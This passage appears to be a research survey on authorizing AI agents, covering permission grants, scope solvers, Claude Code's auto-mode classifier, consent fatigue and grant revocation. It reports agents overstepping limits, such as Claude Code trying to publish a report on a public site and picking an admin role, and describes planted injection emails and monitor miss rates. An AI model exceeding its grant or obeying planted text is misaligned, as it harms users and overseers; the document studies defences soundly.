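Delegated grants and gateway rules both require someone to specify beforehand what a task needs. But agents are useful because they choose how to complete a task, and each approach may need different permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked it too, but would also have blocked a second internal drive that nobody had thought to include.

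*Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, argues against permanent rules. An ordinary program has a fixed purpose, from which its developer can work out what it should be able to do. A general assistant's only fixed purpose is to do what its user asks. Sending money is right if the user asked the assistant to refund customers, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of an inbox. A permanent rule must therefore either permit the theft or block the refunds.

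Rules for a single task, such as Progent's, avoid that problem but raise the question of when to set them. Setting them before the agent reads anything best protects them from planted text, but the person or model setting them then knows less about the task than the agent soon will.

### Choosing a plan to fit the grant

Most systems take the agent's plan as given and work out which permissions it requires. Zhou and Zhang would keep the permissions fixed and have the agent look for a plan that fits them:

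*choose π ∈ Π(g, q) such that A(π) ⊆ G*

Here *g* is the goal and *Π(g, q)* is the set of plans that reach it with at least quality *q*. *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set that the current grant provides. The agent may use any plan that is good enough and requires only permissions already in the grant.

Suppose Maria's assistant has found two ways to produce her summary. In the local plan, it summarises the approved records on the company's own machines. In the upload plan, it sends those records and the rest of the project folder to an outside analysis service, which returns a summary.

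| Permission | In Maria's grant? | Local plan | Upload plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | yes | required | required |
| Read the rest of the project folder | no | not required | required |
| Send files to the analysis service | no | not required | required |
| Send the summary to Alice | yes | required | required |

If both summaries are good enough, the assistant should choose the local plan, because the upload plan requires two permissions that Maria never gave.

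A company that looked only at the upload plan could apply least privilege by removing permission to delete files or to upload them anywhere else. All four permissions in the table would remain, because the plan fails without any one of them. An exact calculation would show that this set is minimal for the plan, even though Maria could have had her summary without any outside company receiving the folder. The unnecessary access comes from the choice of plan, so trimming the plan's permissions cannot remove it.

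If many of the records are poor scans that only the outside service can read, the local plan may not meet the quality threshold, in which case no plan fits the grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent then propose a narrow expansion of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask for clarification. For example, Maria might accept a summary of the typed records alone.

Current agents often choose a more intrusive option than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. The paper argues that agents should consider privilege while they plan, instead of encountering it only when an action is refused. Anthropic reports a similar mistake by Claude Code, which needed to set up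 read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control.

Some plans can't be clearly ranked by privilege. One might require access to Maria's private mailbox while another discloses the records to an outside service, and a company could reasonably prefer either. Zhou and Zhang would present such plans together with their trade-offs. Tests of this behaviour can miss the difficulty. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that one benchmark, ToolPrivBench, left out scenarios in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

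### Where the permissions come from

The formula takes the grant as given, so a person or a program still has to write it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) compares rules written by hand with rules that a language model writes for each task. Its system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as folder names and known email addresses. The model does not receive the contents of emails or files. It writes limits for each tool, with a reason for each limit, and ordinary software enforces them. For a request to answer urgent work email, the limits allowed messages only to addresses at the user's company, required "urgent" in the subject line and forbade deletion.

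Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded immediately.

| Rules | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked forwarding when it was inappropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Written by hand: anything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Written by hand: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
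| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca permitted the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. With Conseca, the agent completed about two fewer tasks out of 20, partly because the rules blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent could not find another way. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because both hand-written policies were much cruder than a careful administrator would write, the agent ran on the old Gemini 1.5 Pro model, and the security test relied on one planted message.

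For Maria's task, Conseca could take Alice's address from a trusted directory and exclude everyone else. It would do worse with a request to follow the instructions in her manager's latest email, because the model that writes the rules isn't given the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that trusting more context would make the rules more accurate but also give attackers more opportunity to influence them.

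A similar system, PAuth, derives permissions for specific operations from the wording of the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that PAuth admitted every harmless task and blocked every hostile call on its own benchmark. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani and colleagues, 2026) cautions that dividing a task into such permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for more than the user intended.

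Another option is to wait for the agent's plan and compute the permissions from it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that does this with existing OAuth scopes:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a plan that lists its tool calls.
2. MiniScope, which runs outside the agent, looks up the scopes that permit each call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.
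4. If the user has not yet granted some of these scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the call passes.

The solver is necessary because choosing the narrowest scope for each call does not always produce the narrowest set of scopes. Suppose one call works with either a scope covering three operations or one covering four, while another call works only with the larger scope. Choosing for each call separately selects both scopes, whose operation counts add up to seven, although the larger scope alone would authorise both calls with a count of four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

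Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and scopes. They report that, overall, the commercial models found the set of scopes that permitted the fewest operations 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. GPT-5's choices permitted 3–12% more operations than the solver's, while those of Qwen 3, an open model, permitted up to about twice as many. These comparisons use the solver's own measure, which counts operations without considering how harmful each one is, so a scope with two destructive operations counts as preferable to one with ten harmless ones.

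The solver also found excess permissions in products already in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, advertised as read-only, requested scopes that permitted 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when 32 operations would have been enough. This was one of six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined.

MiniScope takes its plan from an untrusted agent. If the assistant proposed the upload plan, the solver would correctly compute the scopes for uploading, and only Maria's refusal could prevent the upload. Because MiniScope relies on OAuth scopes, it would not stop the copy to Bob either. Zhu and colleagues consider checking recipients as an extension but worry that asking about each one would overwhelm users.

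In Zhu and colleagues' example of an attack that MiniScope does catch, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and text in the email tells the agent to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete mail, and the user declines. The task then ends without the reply being sent. The researchers measured excess permission, delay and the number of confirmations, but not how many tasks the agent finished.

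A system can also predict what a user would permit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in a range of imagined situations. They trained a system that combines each person's earlier answers with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was most confident about. Without any earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%.

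These figures measure what people said they would share, and Wu and colleagues left other systems to enforce the predictions, so the effect on real tasks is unknown. Participants also often gave too much or too little permission, and a system that learns from their answers can learn those mistakes. Even a correct prediction of what Maria usually allows might lead to the wrong decision. She may usually be happy to copy people at partner firms, which would make Bob a likely recipient, but she did not ask to copy him this time.

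### When the grant is too small

However a company sets permissions, some tasks will turn out to need more than it granted. The agent can then give up, try another method or ask for permission. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits.

NIST warns that frequent questions cause consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without thinking. It compares this to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends its owner login notifications until the owner accepts one. An agent that asks too often can have the same effect on its user without any attacker. Thoughtless approvals also weaken accountability, because the record shows that a person agreed to something they may not have read.

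Claude Code provides the largest body of data on this. It traditionally asked before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

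Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automated replacement. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. But the fall during a session is consistent with consent fatigue, and the same post gives evidence that real users try to avoid the questions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. Starting with too narrow a permission can therefore lead users to grant one that is far too broad.

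*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that users did worse when they wrote simple rules in advance. In the experiment, 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

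The group that set rules blocked a smaller share of excess actions than the others, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. All three completed most of the actions that the tasks required. The rules settled little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Each person wrote four rules, so the group had 35 members, who faced 245 excess actions in total. Of these, 148 (about 60%) went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The 20.1-point difference implies that about 40% went through even in the group that had to approve each action.

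### A model in place of the prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes permission decisions as the agent works, so nobody has to predict the agent's plan. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, standing rules allow routine actions such as reading files, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools return. Text in a document the agent reads therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent cannot argue for its actions. A quick filter flags actions that look risky, and only those go to a slower stage that reasons about them.

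| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The set of 52 is small, but of the three it best matches the case of an assistant that exceeds its grant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has much the same difficulty as a person writing a grant, since both have to decide how much a short request authorises.

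In Maria's case, the classifier would receive a request that names Alice and a call that writes to Bob, which should be enough to block the call. If Maria had asked the agent to send copies to everyone the document lists as a reviewer, the classifier could not check whether Bob was on the list, because it does not receive the document.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings a person back in. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but these users chose the mode, so they may already have differed from those who didn't. Anthropic still recommends that people review risky changes to production systems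 themselves.

### Approving each call or the whole plan

An agent could instead show its user the whole plan and ask for approval once. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. Anthropic gives the only direct comparison in this literature, reporting that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

This difference may mean that people read plans more carefully, as Anthropic suggests, but programmers may instead reject a plan because it would produce poor software. Anthropic does not break down the reasons for rejection. A plan also contains more to object to. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, a 16-step plan would draw at least one about 39% of the time, even if people read it no more carefully.

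The better argument for approving plans is that they show the user which approach the agent would take before it starts work. Maria could see "send the project folder to an outside service" in the plan and ask for a local summary instead. If the assistant asked about each call, the upload might be its ninth question, after eight harmless ones, and refusing it would waste the work already done. But her approval protects the records only if software outside the agent checks each later call against the plan. A plan that says "send the summary to the relevant people" would be too vague for that check.

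The assistant may also have to explore before it can write a useful plan. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising this exploration separately. The assistant could read the approved records but send nothing, then propose a plan within the grant and ask separately about anything that goes beyond it. They would also let one approval cover every call that carries out the same decision, as long as its conditions hold. This should reduce the number of questions, although nobody appears to have measured by how much.

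Exploration brings back the problem of timing, because the assistant may read the line about Bob before it writes the plan. One reasonable approach is to set limits on outcomes before exploration and choose the route afterwards. Maria knows from the start that the summary is for Alice and that the records should stay inside the company. She does not know which folders the assistant will search or which tools it will use, and within those limits she has little reason to care. This approach fails when a task's outcome depends on what the agent reads, as with the list of reviewers.

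### A study that could settle the question

Existing studies measure different drawbacks on different tasks, so a method can look good because nobody measured the drawback it makes worse. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria, and would count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Zhou and Zhang would also count permissions an agent held but never used, since these can go unnoticed when a run succeeds.

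A field study could randomly assign employees to one of three arrangements for their ordinary work: limits fixed before the agent reads anything, approval of a whole plan, or a classifier that judges each action. Researchers would record permissions granted beyond what the task needed, tasks that failed because of a refusal, and harmful actions that a person or model wrongly approved. They could add harmless mock attacks to get enough cases of wrongful approval. If narrow limits left few tasks unfinished and rarely needed expansion, there would be little reason to wait for the agent's plan. If employees had to widen the limits every day and approved bad expansions along with good ones, fixing limits in advance would offer less protection than its supporters claim.

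## Do limits survive translation, delegation and delay?

A well-chosen grant protects Maria only if its limits still apply when the assistant acts. Before then, software may have converted the grant into a token, other agents may have taken over parts of the task, and hours may have passed. Some security designers think properly checking each request is enough. Others argue that requests can pass such checks individually but together exceed what the user allowed, so a service must also check each request against what the rest of the workflow has done.

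### From the grant to the token

Suppose Maria's grant allows only one action, sending this summary, *S*, to Alice. Her company records that policy correctly but issues a token for `mail.send`. The mail service receives no limit on recipients, as with the delegated token earlier, so it delivers the copy addressed to Bob.

Zhou and Zhang state a condition that rules this out: every effect that the controls allow must be one that the approved policy permits. In symbols:

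*α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

- *P* is the approved policy, and *⟦P⟧* is the set of effects it permits.
- *M(P)* is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy.
- *E(M(P))* is the set of effects those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them.
- *α* translates each effect into the policy's own terms, for example from a call containing Bob's address to "send *S* to Bob".

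For Maria's task, *⟦P⟧* contains only "send *S* to Alice". The token also allows "send *S* to Bob", so the system violates the condition even if the assistant never writes to Bob.

The condition limits what controls may allow, but not how much they may block. A system that refused all mail would satisfy it and be useless. The condition also takes the policy as given, so if someone misread Maria's request and put Bob in the policy, sending him a copy would comply.

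The company could meet the condition by putting the recipient and a fingerprint of the summary into a detailed or attenuated token that the mail service enforces, or by checking both at a gateway. According to Zhou and Zhang, software can verify the condition automatically if the policy and the descriptions of effects use a sufficiently simple formal language, the translation *α* leaves out no effect, and nothing bypasses the controls. The requirement on *α* is hard to meet because someone has to know what every call actually does.

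### From a call to what it touches

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access-control system that relies on each application to supply this knowledge. A calendar, for instance, arranges its events by year, month and day. It also provides a function that takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. If an agent with permission to read June asks for June and July, the check works like this:

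1. The calendar's function reports that the call needs permission to read both months.
2. AC4A subtracts the permissions that the user has granted, which leaves July.
3. Because something is left over, AC4A refuses the call and reports what is missing.

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that operate a browser by covering parts of a page before the agent sees it. In one demonstration, an agent allowed to read June's calendar could not add an event to it. The agent later needed separate permissions to book a particular flight on Expedia and to read the user's credit card details.

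The application's function serves as *α*, and AC4A can't check it. If the function returns only January for a call that reads through mid-February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped stays visible. Sharma and Grossman mapped Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, which shows that outsiders can do this work, but a redesign of the page could break their mapping. They call maintaining the mappings the system's most significant practical limitation. Their evidence is two case studies (a game of tic-tac-toe and the flight booking), so it doesn't show how often mappings are wrong in practice.

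Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an effect contract, which explicitly states what data the tool may send, who may receive it and what else the tool may change. These contracts would need the same upkeep, because a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service has a new effect even if its name and arguments stay the same.

Even a correct mapping can fail if a name leads somewhere unexpected. On most computers, a file name can be a link to a different file, and a program can change the link after a check. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many security flaws in coding agents to checks that approved a name while a later step acted on a different object. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is a program called a broker:

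1. The broker works out which file, program or network destination the request would actually reach.
2. It applies the policy to that object.
3. If the policy requires approval, the broker shows a reviewer the real object. The approval covers only this request and this object, works once and expires after ten minutes.
4. As it carries out the request, the broker confirms that it has reached the object it authorised, and otherwise stops.

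Email has a similar problem with mailing lists. Suppose Maria approves a message to a list whose only member is Alice, and someone adds Bob before the assistant sends it. Under Commey's rule, the mail system would show Maria the list's members and check them again before delivery.

Commey tested ZTAC and simpler protections on 74 scripted attacks:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
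| A list of permitted tools and destinations | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC's broker, without the sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC held another 14 attacks for review, so their outcome depends on the reviewer. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only four of seven longer workflows. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, and the prototype runs only on macOS. While building the prototype, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them mismatches between a name and an object. The rule therefore seems sound, but even a designer looking for these mismatches can miss some.

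### One item, two buyers

Some limits apply to several requests together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates this to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Neither has more authority than the agent that appointed it, so the delegation satisfies the usual rule of attenuation. If both buy, however, the user ends up with two items. An attenuated token can prevent each purchasing agent from buying more than the original agent could, but it doesn't limit their combined purchases.

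A shared count helps only if the agents can't both consult it at the same moment. If both look before either has bought anything, each will find that one purchase remains. The server that keeps the count therefore has to check the limit and set aside the purchase in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. It accepts a request only if:

*bought + reserved + requested ≤ limit*

With a limit of one, it would work as follows:

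1. Agent A asks to reserve one item. The server calculates 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is within the limit, and records the reservation before it considers any other request.
2. Agent B asks for one item. The server calculates 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and refuses.
3. Agent A makes its purchase, and the server changes the item from reserved to bought.
4. If the shop had instead confirmed that the purchase failed, the server would have released the reservation, and Agent B could have tried.

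A single agent can also exceed the limit by retrying. Suppose A's request to the shop times out. The shop may never have received the order, or it may have charged the card but its reply was lost. If A orders again, the user may receive two items.

Programmers usually prevent duplicate purchases by giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier, so that the shop can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that this works less well for agents. An ordinary program resends the same order, but an agent may change it, split it in two or use a different tool. If the agent goes to another shop, that shop has no record of the first order. The server should therefore keep the reservation until it learns what happened to the original request. This could block a legitimate purchase for a long time if the first shop never answers. Releasing the reservation early risks a duplicate,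 which a refund can repair if the action was a purchase but not if it was a disclosure.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a system that keeps records of this kind. It checks an agent's identity, its permission and the current policy, then admits, denies or escalates the action. For each admitted action, it issues a single-use token and adds an entry to a signed ledger. The token should stop one admission from being used for two purchases, but the server could still admit two purchases separately unless the policy check also consulted a shared count.

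Defenders of checking each request can rightly reply that a reservation is also a check on a request, so the disagreement is mostly about which records the check should consult. Zhou and Zhang's condition covers this case if its sets contain whole histories instead of single effects. Two tokens without a shared count allow a history with two purchases, but the policy permits only one.

### Warnings along a chain of agents

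A check could also consider whether other agents in the workflow have been compromised. Suppose Maria's assistant, A, asks a research agent, B, to collect some figures, and B asks a third agent, C, to store them in a company database. If an attacker takes over A after it has delegated the work, B and C still have valid credentials, so a database that checks only C would accept C's requests. The problem can also start with C, which might read a hostile document and return misleading results to B.

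Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose passing security warnings in both directions along such a chain. A warning about A can restrict what B and C may do. A warning about C can lead the system to reassess B and A, but only for the work that depends on C. The rule for combining permissions is again an intersection:

*effective permission = delegated limit ∩ actions the branch's mode allows ∩ actions the policy allows in the current conditions*

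A branch is the chain of delegations behind a particular piece of work. Its mode can be normal, restricted or "jail", in which the agents might be able to read approved diagnostic files and do little else. The policy also determines which agents' conditions matter for which actions. Khan and Syed work through examples like these, in which C has permission to read and write and A's condition matters only for writing:

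| Situation | May C read? | May C write? |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | yes | yes |
| A warning reports that A's security has deteriorated | yes | no |
| The required report on A is missing or out of date | yes | no |
| C has read untrusted material, and its branch is in jail mode | only what jail mode allows | no |
| A warning concerns an agent outside the chain | yes | yes |

This approach would let a company contain a problem without stopping every agent. B could continue with tasks that don't depend on C.

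The evaluation consists of worked examples and arguments for five properties, with no experiment. One is that a warning can never give an agent more authority than its original delegation did, which follows directly from the intersection. Khan and Syed leave open whether their system would do better than a well-configured alternative that also takes the whole chain into account.

Its assumptions are also demanding. The delegation records and the policy software must be reliable, every protected action must pass through a checkpoint, and some other system must detect problems and report them promptly. If nobody notices the line about Bob, no warning goes out and the assistant's branch stays in normal mode. As with trust scores, false warnings could stop legitimate work. Because of the rule about missing reports, a monitoring failure could also block agents that have done nothing wrong.

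### Withdrawing a grant

If Maria decides that Alice should not receive the summary after all, the effect of revoking the grant depends on how much of the task the assistant has already done.

| When Maria revokes the grant | What revocation can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads the records | The reading and everything after it | Nothing |
| After it reads them, before it requests the email | The email | The assistant's copy of the records |
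| After it submits the request, before delivery | A second attempt, but the first only if the mail service can cancel it | A message that may still arrive |
| After delivery | Further messages | Alice's copy |

If the request times out after submission, revocation stops the assistant from trying again but doesn't show whether Alice received the first message. Zhou and Zhang would base recovery rules on what each service can do, since only some services can cancel a pending request, recognise duplicates or report an outcome.

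News of a revocation also takes time to spread. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating how many requests an agent could still make under a withdrawn grant:

*late requests = requests per second × (token lifetime + delay in spreading the news)*

The token's lifetime and the delay add up because the agent might renew its token just before the news arrives. With a five-minute token and a ten-second delay, an assistant that makes one request every ten seconds could make about 31 more requests. A 30-second token would reduce this to four, but the assistant needs only one to send the summary.

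VERA is a method for deciding which agents should lose their authority. Suppose Maria's assistant and a colleague's assistant both use the same summarising agent, which passes some work to a translation agent at another firm. Maria then withdraws her grant. If the system cancels everything below that grant, it also interrupts her colleague's work. If it cancels only agents inside Maria's company, the translation agent keeps its authority, which would be wrong if the summarising agent had depended on Maria alone.

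Under VERA's rule, an agent loses authority only if every chain of grants leading to it includes the withdrawn one:

*agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)*

*G* is the network of grants, *e* is the withdrawn grant, and *reach* is the set of agents that still have a valid chain of grants from a trusted starting point. The symbol \ removes the second set from the first. The summarising and translation agents both keep their authority here, because the colleague's grant still leads to them.

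The system has to calculate the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together. If Maria and her colleague withdraw their grants at the same time, a system might calculate the effect of each withdrawal as though the other grant still existed. Both calculations would then show that no agent loses authority, even though no valid grant remains.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid grant, VERA kept the agent active, whereas cancelling everything below the withdrawn grant never did. Across a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling only within one organisation gave exactly the right result 49% of the time. The runs repeated 25 controlled set-ups, and the scoring used VERA's own definition of the right result, so its perfect score mainly shows that the software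 follows its rule.

Rechecking the complete network of grants also gave the right result in all 1,960 cases. A company whose central server holds every grant could therefore do without VERA's signed proofs. The proofs are more useful when agents belong to several organisations and no single server holds all the grants.

VERA's rule assumes that one valid grant is enough, so it does not suit agents that need approval from two people. It also leaves open what a surviving agent may do with material it already has. The colleague's grant keeps the summarising agent running, but should not let it continue using Maria's records. Agent-ZTA reduces this risk by checking each request against the specific chain of grants that supports it.

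### The case for existing standards

Most of these problems involve several agents, several organisations or long delays, which many deployments may not have. Maria's assistant, for example, works directly for her inside one company. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well and that short-lived workload credentials are ready for use. Her company could issue five-minute tokens, list the permitted recipients where the mail service supports this, and keep shared counts on a central server. Zhou and Zhang accept that reservations and identifiers for repeated requests are well-established techniques. Using these established techniques would avoid adding new systems that could fail or block legitimate work.

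Many organisations haven't yet adopted these basics. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Organisations that use shared keys would probably benefit more from replacing them with narrow, short-lived tokens than from installing VERA or Agent-ZTA.

Otsuka and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current technology has structural gaps. They find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, although token exchange can name the parties and transaction tokens are meant to carry a request's context between programs. Short token lifetimes limit how long an agent can act, but not how much it can do in that time, so two agents can exceed a purchase limit within seconds. The case for existing standards is therefore strongest when one company controls the whole workflow and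 adds shared records, which the tokens don't provide.

It is unclear how many deployments fit that description. Liu and colleagues examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and found that 31 of 47 workflow graphs contained a step that could follow from more than one other step. This suggests that shared components are common. But the graphs show only how programs pass work along, not who granted authority to whom or how often anyone withdrew it.

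Several measurements would help to decide the matter:

| What to measure | What would favour existing standards |
|---|---|
| Workflows with more than one delegation or organisation | They are a small share of the total |
| Breaches of a user's limits in which every request passed its own check | They are rare once tokens include recipients and amounts |
| Duplicate or excess purchases after timeouts and simultaneous requests | An ordinary central count prevents nearly all of them |
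| Actions between a user's withdrawal and the last use of the old grant | Short lifetimes leave few harmful ones |
| Legitimate work that reservations, warnings or revocations block | The newer systems block much more of it |

Zhou and Zhang propose tests that introduce timeouts, competing requests and changes to grants, because ordinary successful runs would reveal little. Khan and Syed would give each system they compare the same permissions and tools, then record whether unaffected work continues and how long decisions take. The comparison should include a well-run conventional system with short-lived tokens and a central count. If VERA or Agent-ZTA prevented no more breaches than that system, a company that controls its whole workflow would have little reason to adopt them. Agents that work across several firms would need a separate test, because they may have no central server to compare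 against.
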